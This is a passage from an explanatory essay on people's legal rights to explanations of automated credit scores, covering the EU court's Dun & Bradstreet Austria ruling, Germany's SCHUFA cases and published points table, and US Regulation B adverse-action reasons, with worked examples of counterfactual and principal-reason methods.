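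Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to an explanation. They relied mainly on the word "meaningful". They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, usually not a specialist, and should at least let that person exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could neatly separate a description of a system from an explanation of one decision.

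The dispute matters most for complex models. For the invented loan score, a full description of the points rule already explains applicant A's refusal. But when a model has thousands of interacting terms, a general statement that the lender considers income, address and payment history doesn't explain why any particular applicant was refused.

### CK's contract and the expert's list

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by an agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

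According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how her score came about. Equal weighting reveals little about a score, even if it is true. If a lender told an applicant that income, address and payment history counted equally, the applicant would still not know how many points their income had earned, or how many the next income band would add.

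CK had won, but she received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, saying that the agency had already told her enough. CK challenged this refusal in Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which thought the city had no power to reconsider an enforceable ruling. But an Austrian enforcement order must specify the required act so precisely that nobody can doubt whether the agency has performed it, and the 2019 ruling had required only "meaningful information".

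The court therefore appointed a university professor to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert listed four items as the minimum: the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The formula had to reproduce CK's actual score from her values. By the same standard, A would receive the three entries, the points rule, the values +20, +10 and −30, and the ranges of income and residence that earn each number of points. A could then redo the sum and see how far the score was from the next band.

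The expert also wanted a way to test whether the disclosed formula was the one the agency used. The agency would have to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, at least 100 in all, and document how it reached each one. The court could instead select a smaller number, with a minimum of 25. The agency would have to explain any score that did not fit the formula, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its computer systems.

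CK's own score could not provide this test, because many formulas fit a single score. A lender could falsely tell A that everyone starts with 20 points and that missed payments do not matter, and A's score would still come to 50 (20 + 20 + 10). The score of an applicant with the same income and address but no missed payment would show that this rule is false, because the rule predicts 50 for that person and the real score is 80.

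The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought the agency's information was very probably untrue. It showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of her credit assessment. The court argued that the right of access would be empty if people could not check the answers they received, because any controller could then give false ones. It therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can establish that it is accurate.

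### The judgment of 27 February 2025

The Court of Justice began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information and the Romanian version for relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest both that information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It drew on the Czech and Polish versions to interpret "logic", since their terms translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the provision covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to obtain a result automatically.

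The Court then considered the context. Article 12 requires controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, including when they give information about automated decisions. Finally, the Court considered the purpose and held that Article 15(1)(h) exists mainly to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. People cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. With support from Recital 71, the Court found a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

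The ruling largely settled the scholarly dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Like them, the Court found the right in Article 15 and based its content on what people need to exercise their other rights. But the ruling covers only automated decisions under Article 22. If a loan officer genuinely weighs a score against other evidence, the applicant may not have this right. However, the Court had earlier held in C-634/21 that a score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

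The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" excludes what ISO/IEC call a justification, an account that would support the decision whether or not it played any part in it. A complex formula on its own or a detailed description of every computing step is not concise and intelligible enough, so a company cannot comply by sending out its source code. It also cannot refuse to explain a decision because the system is too complex. The Court objected to complex formulas, however, so a lender with a three-line points rule could probably disclose the rule with a few sentences of explanation.

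The judgment is less clear about how much detail the explanation must contain. It requires that people be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds "and how they have been used". Before the ruling, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had proposed in his advisory opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that controllers also describe how they weight the criteria. The judgment's general standard does not mention weighting, but a list of data alone would hardly explain the procedure applied to them.

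### Trade secrets

Austrian law had supported the agency's refusal to say more. The national data protection act generally excluded the right of access where access would endanger a trade secret, and Austria's Supreme Court regarded profiling algorithms as trade secrets. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien observed that companies regularly cited secrecy so they could give rudimentary answers or none.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of interests that must be weighed case by case. Secrecy may justify withholding some of the information, but not all of it. A controller that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data,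 such as the comparison scores on the expert's list.

The company that benefits from secrecy thus no longer decides how much stays secret. But under this procedure, an official may see the formula while the applicant does not. The Vienna court had already warned that this could prevent people from contesting decisions about them.

### What CK could and could not check

The Court did not adopt the expert's list and left it to the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to tell CK. The table compares the list with what the judgment guarantees.

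| Item on the expert's list | What the judgment provides | What CK could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her data | Access to the data and an account of which data the agency used | Whether the entries are correct |
| The formula | An intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles, not necessarily the full algorithm | Whether the reasoning makes sense, but not the arithmetic |
| The value for each factor | Access to her actual credit profile, with no express right to each value | Whether the result was good or bad, but perhaps not what each entry contributed |
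| The intervals | Possibly a statement of how different data would have changed the result | Whether a particular change would have mattered, if the statement is true |
| Other people's scores | Disclosure only as far as an authority or court allows | Nothing, unless she receives them |

The Court only partly answered the question about accuracy. It noted that the opening words of Article 15(1) already let people check their personal data. If the agency had withheld the profile it prepared for the operator, CK could demand it. If that profile differed from the favourable result the agency had reported to her, the agency had to explain how it had produced the one it had prepared for the operator.

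These rights help CK check the input data and the result, but not the connection between them. Suppose the agency writes that a recent change of address lowered her score. She can confirm the change and see the score, but without the formula or comparison cases she cannot tell whether the change lowered it. Richard de la Tour had proposed that people receive enough information to verify a causal link between the method and the result, and thought anonymised examples of similar cases could help them understand a decision. The Court did not include the verification requirement in its answer.

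The law therefore requires a faithful explanation but gives the recipient little way to check that it is faithful. An authority could check, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from a controller. In CK's case, the expert's list and the Court's standard would have worked best together. CK could understand a plain letter but had no way to check it. Disclosing the formula as well would have given an expert something to check, even though few customers would understand it. The judgment does not prevent a court from ordering both, subject to the trade-secret procedure.

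### How different data would have changed the result

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2018) had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to inform people without explaining a model's inner workings. To find the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different result, they used this definition:

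counterfactual = arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the desired result. The squared term is zero if the altered data produce exactly that result. The distance d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The weight λ sets the penalty for missing the desired result, and raising it rules out small changes that do not achieve it.

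For A, the real score is 50 and the desired score is 80. Suppose moving up one band or removing one missed payment counts as a distance of 1.

| Change to A's data | Score | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 900λ |
| Income up one band | 70 | 100λ + 1 |
| Missed payment removed | 80 | 1 |
| Income and address each up one band | 80 | 2 |

If λ is only 0.001, making no change has the lowest value, 0.9, so the search returns A's own data. If λ is 1, removing the missed payment has the lowest value, 1. This change gives the closest counterfactual, but not the only correct one.

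Which change is closest depends on how the lender measures distance. If it counts removing a missed payment as a distance of 3, because people cannot undo a payment they really missed, raising both bands is closer, at 2. Two lenders with the same points rule could therefore send A different but true letters, one about the missed payment and the other about income and address.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, so that a euro of income does not count the same as a year at an address. They also recommended giving several different counterfactuals. The Court did not say how many a controller should give or who chooses how to measure the changes. The Court's phrase "the extent to which" suggests more than one example, but a company could argue that one is enough.

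In CK's case, the agency calculated the score and the operator refused the contract. Explaining what would have changed the refusal requires both the agency's formula and the score at which the operator turns customers away, but each company may know only its own part.

Counterfactuals suit companies that want to protect a formula, because they reveal only a few of its results. They can be poor advice even when true, and they are less useful to someone who wants to object to the rule itself. A learns that one missed payment made the difference, but not whether a 30-point deduction is reasonable.

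### How Austria has applied the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent guidance to the body that represents credit agencies. The authority expected a high standard of disclosure. It thought a general description of the scoring method would probably be insufficient, and it required information about the individual case. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

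That September, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the judgment to information that a credit agency had sent. An energy supplier had welcomed a man as a customer after an intermediary applied on his behalf, then cancelled the contract a minute later because of a score from the agency, KSV1870. When he asked for an explanation, the agency listed its variables and told him that they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found this worthless because no other effect is conceivable. The agency had also indicated that payment problems count against a person and property counts in their favour, but the authority thought anyone would know that.

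The authority gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The agency had to disclose which of the man's data it used and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score. It also had to explain how important each input was, how each influenced the result, and how the score could affect a contract, all in terms an average person could understand. The requirement to explain each input's importance restores part of what CK's expert had wanted, though the man might still be unable to recalculate the score.

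The supplier also owed the man an explanation, even though the authority accepted that the supplier could lawfully automate its decisions. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each one by hand for 30 minutes would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time jobs. The exception that allowed the supplier to automate did not cover the agency, because the agency had no contract with the man and was not seeking one. The authority prohibited the agency from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. Both companies could appeal.

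The agency had already rechecked the man's score by hand and changed it in his favour after he threatened to sue over incorrect data, but it had not given him an adequate explanation. By the time the score changed, he had signed a more expensive contract with another supplier.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can demand an explanation. In June 2026 it annulled a ruling that had required a credit agency to disclose the logic behind another man's score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court had considered it enough that the score was generally a decisive factor in such decisions.

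The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that Article 15(1)(h) applies only to a specific automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The lower court had not established that the company had made such a decision about this man, and the possibility that it had was not enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already taken this position in December 2025. In its 2026 ruling, it relied on the Court of Justice's earlier judgment about when a score counts as a decision, and did not discuss what an explanation must contain.

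CK and the energy customer would both have met this condition, because each could point to a refused contract. A customer who notices only that an online shop no longer offers payment by invoice would find it harder to meet, because they may not know whether a score was the reason. The shop is more likely than the credit agency to have a record of the decision, and Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to know whether automated decision-making exists, so the customer's best first step may be to ask the shop.

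## Germany's SCHUFA credit score: from a secret formula to a published points table

Most disputes in Germany about explaining a credit score involve SCHUFA, a private business and the country's largest credit bureau. It has data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) notes in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that this is almost every adult in the country. Opening a current account or signing a phone contract regularly leads to a SCHUFA check.

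Like CK in Austria, German consumers first sought an explanation of a score they could not calculate. In March 2026, SCHUFA offered a different remedy by launching a new score and publishing the points behind it.

### The old score and the letters about it

Under its old statistical method, SCHUFA compared the data it held about a person with groups of people who had had similar data in the past, and calculated how likely the person was to pay. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria and six separate scores for different industries. In 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep the formula and the weights secret.

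SCHUFA sorted its criteria into "data types", according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). General data included a person's date of birth, gender and number of addresses. Other types covered past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use, and the length of the credit history. In some circumstances, SCHUFA also used address data.

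In 2023 several people asked SCHUFA what it knew about them. Each received a letter listing the stored data and every score SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. A table gave the date and name of each score, its value, a rating level, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each data type. The letter also included a "base score", a percentage SCHUFA calculated only for the consumer.

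This was much more than CK had received, but it left obvious questions open. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter that one man received in October 2023. His base score was 20.22 percent. For enquiries from a single bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13 percent to 22.43 percent. The letter did not explain this tenfold difference, so he could not tell whether SCHUFA had used different industry scores or his data had changed between enquiries.

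The risk ratings were not enough either, because the letter did not state how SCHUFA combined them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's payment record is rated 90 out of 100 and the length of their credit history is rated 30. If the payment record has a weight of 80 percent and the credit history 20 percent, the overall result is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. If the weights are reversed, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42. The same two ratings can therefore produce a good result or a poor one. Raising the lower rating by 10 would add 2 points in the first case and 8 in the second, so the person cannot tell whether a longer credit history would help much.

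### When a score is itself a decision

People who wanted to know more first had to establish that SCHUFA owed them an explanation. The company had long argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank decided whether to lend. Banks, however, referred disappointed customers back to SCHUFA.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action, and the applicant sued.

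The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly because otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, since it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

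The ruling made SCHUFA, which knew the method, responsible for explaining it, but this duty now depended on how others used the score. The score is decisive if a bank refuses everyone below a certain value, but not if a loan officer gives it little weight beside a salary slip and an interview, even though SCHUFA's calculation is the same.

A consumer who was refused could rarely prove which of these had happened, because the bank held the evidence. Some courts still put the burden of proof on the consumer. The Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg, OLG Nürnberg (2025), did so in an order announcing that it intended to dismiss a consumer's appeal. It also declined to make the credit bureau supply the missing facts, reasoning that the bureau knew no more about its customers' decisions than the consumer did.

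### The rulings of 21 October 2026

Four people who had received the 2023 letters sued SCHUFA (cases I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that they wanted to know how the company had calculated their scores and to recover their legal costs. The Regional Court of Chemnitz rejected one man's request for the calculation. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden partly reversed the outcome and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria.

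SCHUFA won its appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in all four cases. The court held that the duty to explain a score's calculation arises only where the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract. It set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to the Dresden court, which must now examine whether each score had that effect. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

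However, the judges made proof easier for consumers. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable contract decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. According to Rijo, the judgments name six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

The old letters, though not useful as explanations, can help customers show that the presumption applies, because their tables list when each company received a score. If SCHUFA sent a score to a bank on 3 May and the bank refused a loan on 4 May, the letter and the refusal together may be enough. SCHUFA must then provide any evidence that the bank had another reason. It may not know the reason, but it is better placed than the customer to ask, because the bank buys its scores.

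The judges held that the 2023 letters do not suffice where a score was decisive. Rijo, who read the full judgments, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. In the invented example above, the person would learn why the length of their credit history scored only 30 and whether it counted for a fifth of the result or four-fifths.

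The judgments leave open how detailed this explanation must be, and the Dresden court has to decide. "Your payment record counted most" describes a weighting, and so does a list giving a percentage for every data type. A refused applicant might learn from the short statement which entries to check, but an expert would need the percentages to test whether the explanation matches the score.

SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges rejected this as a general claim, much as the Court of Justice had rejected Austria's blanket exception for trade secrets in CK's case. The argument is also weak for broad data types. A competitor who learned that credit history counts for a fifth of a score would still not know which of more than 250 criteria produced the rating for that history, or how. SCHUFA may have a better claim to secrecy for those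 details, but it will have to justify that claim for particular pieces of information.

The judges also questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the base score. SCHUFA calculates that score only for the consumer, so it can hardly have decided whether a bank would lend. Oddly, this means consumers have the weakest claim to an explanation of the score that SCHUFA addressed to them.

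Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, praises the new rule on proof but criticises the rest of the rulings. Under them, people who simply want to know what the system calculates about them get nothing, and they gain the right to look more closely only after missing out on a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that this reduces the right of access from a means of controlling one's own data to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

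The objection has merit, because an error in the data does harm when it leads to a refusal. Someone who knew beforehand which wrong entry was lowering their score the most would correct it before applying. But the federal judges had less freedom than the criticism suggests. Article 15(1)(h) ties the information to automated decisions under Article 22, and a score that no company has relied on is hard to describe as a decision. People can still ask for their stored data at any time and look for mistakes, but they cannot demand to be told in advance which mistakes matter.

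### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026. It uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250, and the company publishes how many points each can add. A person's score is the sum of these points, so consumers now get the full rule instead of a description of it.

Someone with no payment default receives 264 points for that criterion. A person also receives between 0 and 117 points based on recent enquiries about credit cards and current accounts, with more points for fewer enquiries. The other criteria include the age of the person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address.

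Suppose a person has 695 points, no payment default, and so many recent enquiries that they earn nothing for that criterion. The score then breaks down as follows:

264 (no default) + 0 (enquiries) + 431 (the other ten criteria) = 695

If the person stops applying for cards and accounts until the old enquiries no longer count, and nothing else changes, the score becomes 264 + 117 + 431 = 812. Waiting adds 117 points, as it would for anyone else who moved from the bottom of that criterion to the top.

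The sum also shows the limits on how much a person can raise their score. A consumer who already has the full 117 points for enquiries cannot gain more from them. If 431 points come from criteria that change slowly, such as the age of a card, the consumer knows that those will improve mainly with time.

The published table also makes it easier to test whether a disclosed formula is genuine. The expert in CK's case had wanted other people's scores for this test. Because the formula is now public and the same for everyone, consumers can add up their own points and compare the total with their SCHUFA score. A false table would escape detection only if it matched every score that consumers checked.

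Consumers can check only the score that SCHUFA shows them. Hubrig writes that the company has been gradually switching to the new model since the spring, so for a time a consumer may add up a new score while a bank uses an old one. Consumers who are refused because of an old score still have no remedy except the explanation that the October rulings require.

| What the consumer wants to know | SCHUFA's letters of 2023 | The explanation SCHUFA owes after a decisive score | The published points |
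|---|---|---|---|
| Which information counted | Stored data and broad data types | How SCHUFA rated each data type | The twelve criteria |
| How much each part counted | A risk rating for each type, without weights | How SCHUFA weighed the ratings, in detail still to be settled | The points for each criterion |
| Whether the score is right | The consumer cannot check | The consumer probably cannot check without an expert | The consumer can add up the points |
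| When the information is available | On request | After an unfavourable contract decision | Before applying for anything |
| What score the company requires | Not included | Probably not included, since the company sets it | Not included |

The last row matters to anyone planning an application. The person with 695 points knows that waiting for the enquiries to lapse could raise the score to 812, but not whether the bank's limit is 700 or 850. A much smaller improvement would be enough if the limit is 700, while the wait alone would not be enough if it is 850. The limit is the bank's own figure, as the corresponding one in CK's case was the phone operator's.

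The points table also doesn't explain why each item is worth the points it is. A clean payment record earns 264 points, but the table doesn't show how much more often people with past defaults later fail to pay than people without them. As with the invented loan score, a consumer can reproduce the number exactly and still not know what it implies about repayment.

### What people complained about

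Consumers kept complaining after March, which suggests that they had lacked more than the ability to calculate their score. vzbv collected accounts that people gave to consumer advice centres across Germany between March and May 2026, and found that many could not understand their new rating or thought it unfair.

Advisers wrote up cases they found especially noteworthy, so vzbv warns that the cases do not show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People whose score improved had little reason to visit an advice centre. vzbv also campaigns for stricter rules on scoring. The cases do show what kinds of trouble people can have with a published score, but vzbv's headings group together several kinds that call for different remedies.

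Some people could not understand how they got their rating. In a case dated one day after the launch, a consumer in Saxony could not tell which factors had changed their score or how to improve it. Another in Bavaria put specific questions to SCHUFA and received only a general explanation. A third, in Hesse, complained that the old system had just raised their rating when the new one sharply lowered it a day later.

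Many of these people wanted to know why their score had changed. The points table explains only the new score, and explaining the change would also require the old weights, which remain secret. A person whose rating fell from "excellent" to "acceptable" can see every point they failed to earn in March 2026, but not what the previous formula had credited them with. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says that people cannot compare the two scores directly. This is correct, but it would not satisfy someone whose rating had dropped two classes overnight.

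These complaints are therefore weaker evidence against the table than they appear. A fairer test would be whether people who have forgotten their old score can add up their new one and predict how a later change would affect it. A few of the complaints do suggest that some people would fail this test. People who asked how the new score itself worked either had not found the points or could not apply them to their own records, and a general reply from SCHUFA did not help them.

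Others understood the criteria quite well and thought them absurd. One regularly compared prices and switched suppliers, and resented losing points for it. Another asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt his score of 695 was unfair. Several objected to the criterion for the oldest credit card, which they thought rewarded living on credit. A 22-year-old complained that the system treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks.

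Better explanations would not help these consumers. Their complaints are evidence that disclosure worked, because they could not object to losing points for changing suppliers without knowing about the rule. Under the old score, they might have suspected such a rule, but SCHUFA could have declined to discuss it. Readers of the published table can ask whether the points for each of the twelve criteria are reasonable.

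They may still be wrong about the statistics. A criterion can predict missed payments without causing them, even if it seems irrelevant to a careful person who meets it. Wealthy people don't always pay their bills on time, and SCHUFA may give a solvent man a middling score because people with similar records defaulted more often. A consumer cannot judge this from the table and has to trust SCHUFA or a regulator that has seen the data. The 22-year-old has a different objection, which accuracy figures would not answer. Nobody that age can have held a credit card for fifteen years, so a criterion can disadvantage young people without mentioning age.

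Publishing the points has also changed how some people behave. vzbv reports that some consumers feel compelled to avoid switching banks or suppliers to protect their score. This resembles the gaming that Grady feared from students. Someone who keeps an expensive electricity contract to save points loses money and is no more likely to repay a loan. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for changes of contract. One cause of the problem is data protection law, which does not always allow SCHUFA to keep counting a contract after it ends, so a customer who changes banks can lose the benefit of a long history with the old one.

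A last group of complaints concerned SCHUFA's conduct. A consumer in Lower Saxony wrote at the beginning of April to ask for information and a correction. SCHUFA received the letter but had not replied a month later. Another consumer from the same state wanted to correct the recorded age of an address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if the consumer paid for and supplied a registration certificate, and it did not say where the entry had come from. SCHUFA told a third consumer only that the score was correct.

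An interpretable model does little to solve these problems. The table would show the consumer with the wrong address how many points the mistake took off their score, which is useful to know before paying for a certificate. But a correct score still depends on correct entries, and even a consumer who can recalculate the score needs someone at SCHUFA to read their letter and correct the record.

### What the law requires since November 2026

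Since 20 November 2026, two new sets of rules have applied to scores like SCHUFA's. Germany adopted both in the act that implements the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive.

The first is section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. After C-634/21, SCHUFA needed a legal basis under Article 22 for scores that determine decisions about contracts. Like the Austrian agency in the energy supplier's case, a credit bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it needs either their consent or a law that authorises such decisions. The Court of Justice left the German courts to decide whether the country's existing provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, and section 37a is meant to end that uncertainty.

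vzbv describes it as Germany's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, with requirements for transparency, for comprehensible results and for the data that a bureau may use. Individuals continue to enforce their rights under the GDPR, so the October rulings on when SCHUFA owes an explanation keep their importance.

The limits on data may change the score itself. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected in February that the draft banned the use of address data without exception, and thought the text would not provide legal certainty. An address can stand in for a neighbourhood's income or ethnic make-up, which is the obvious reason for a ban. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a criterion that counts only how long somebody has lived in one place. The consumer who asked what a flat had to do with money would presumably argue that it would, but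 SCHUFA might disagree, because its old system filed the number of a person's addresses under general data and kept "address data" as a separate type.

Article 18 of the directive requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay before granting consumer credit, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health information. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express their own view and ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if it relied on automated processing,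 disclose that.

This right is easier to use than the one in the GDPR. It applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a borrower does not have to show that a score was decisive, and a loan officer's involvement does not remove the right. Borrowers can also use it without having been refused, which answers part of Hubrig's criticism, though only for credit. The right would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not consumer credit, and it does not cover a tenant turned away by a landlord.

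Article 18 requires the bank to explain its assessment, although the Court of Justice had considered the bank unable to explain a SCHUFA score. That was true of the old score, when a bank could have passed on little more than a probability and some risk ratings. With the new score, a loan officer can go through the twelve criteria with the customer, identify where the customer lost the most points, and add the one figure missing from SCHUFA's table, the minimum score the bank accepts.

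## The United States: stating the reasons for an adverse decision

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before people called credit scores AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress added a duty to state reasons, partly to expose discrimination and partly to teach applicants where their credit was weak. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on them.

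A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards. The duty covers refusals by both loan officers and computers, so applicants, unlike people scored by SCHUFA, do not have to show that a score was decisive.

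The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". This is a faithfulness requirement, and it covers which stages of the process led to the refusal. If an application passes scoring and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

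The commentary, however, does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must list it as a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Regulation B does not require lenders to use a model that a person can follow or to disclose the model's formula or weights.

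### Two ways to pick reasons from a score

A score may use dozens of factors, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender has to choose which to state. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average is taken either from applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or from all applicants.

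The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. In the invented loan score, everyone starts with 50 points and needs 80. Applicant B has no missed payments and gets 20 points for income but none for years at the current address. B's total is 70, so the lender refuses the loan.

Suppose ten past applicants scored 80 or 90, which the lender treats as near the pass mark. Four had 20 points for income and 10 for address, four had 20 for each, and two had 40 for income, 20 for address and one missed payment. They averaged 24 points for income, 16 for address and −6 for missed payments. Most of the lender's applicants earn more than this group. Suppose the averages for all applicants are 38 for income, 12 for address and again −6 for missed payments.

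| Factor | B's points | Average near the pass mark | B's shortfall | Average of all applicants | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| Years at address | 0 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −6 | None | −6 | None |

B's main problem is the address when B is compared with the people who only just passed, but income when B is compared with all applicants. The commentary accepts either method, and both notices would be accurate because B scored lower than other applicants on both factors.

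The two methods sometimes give the same main reason. Applicant A has 20 points for income and 10 for address, and has missed one payment. A is 24 points below both averages on missed payments and no more than 18 below on anything else, so both methods put the missed payment first. They differ when an applicant is moderately weak on several factors, which is also when the applicant most needs help working out what went wrong.

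With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by listing both income and address, but a lender with forty factors cannot list them all, and the two methods might produce largely different sets of four. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar to either of these methods". Since the two can give different results, lenders have considerable room to choose a method, and the commentary does not require them to tell applicants which one they used.

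Both methods also require a model that awards separate points for each factor. A model with thousands of interacting terms does not do this, so the lender must first estimate each factor's share, usually with a feature attribution method. "Substantially similar" results are then hard to define, because neither standard method can be applied directly for comparison.

### Reasons as advice

B might reasonably read the notice as advice. If it cites the address, B would naturally stay put and apply again later, and if it cites income, B might look for a second job. Either would work, since moving up one band would bring the score to 80 for address or 90 for income. But neither notice shows this, and B could spend a year in a second job when waiting at the same address would have been enough.

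In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) argued that counterfactual explanations and statements of principal reasons share a weakness. Both single out a few factors and leave out the rest, so they depend on assumptions about which changes are possible and how hard each would be for the person to make.

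One assumption is that a person can change one factor without altering the others. Suppose an applicant with no missed payments scores 70, including 20 points for address and none for income. Both methods give income as the reason. The applicant then takes a better-paid job in another city, gaining 20 points for income but losing all 20 for address. The notice was accurate, but acting on it left the score at 70.

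Another assumption is that statistics can put different changes on a common scale, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan objected that the spread of a factor in the data does not measure how hard it is for a particular person to change it. Staying at the same address for two more years is easy for a settled homeowner but may be impossible for a tenant whose lease is ending. A lender that wanted to recommend the easiest change would need to know much more about the applicant's life, which would create a privacy problem.

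Changes can also disadvantage applicants outside the decision, as when German consumers kept expensive electricity contracts to protect their SCHUFA scores. The advice may also become outdated. If B waits two years for the next address band and the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 90, B will be refused again with a score of 80. The lender chooses which factors to highlight but bears none of these consequences. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan were concerned that this gives lenders the power to select reasons that suit themselves.

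A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't tell the applicant how to get approved. Someone who learns that their time at their current address counted against them can check whether the lender has the right moving date. Someone who suspects discrimination can ask whether the lender treats other people with the same record differently. Neither use depends on what the person can change or how hard the change would be. Regulation B does not guarantee that correcting a listed factor will lead to approval.

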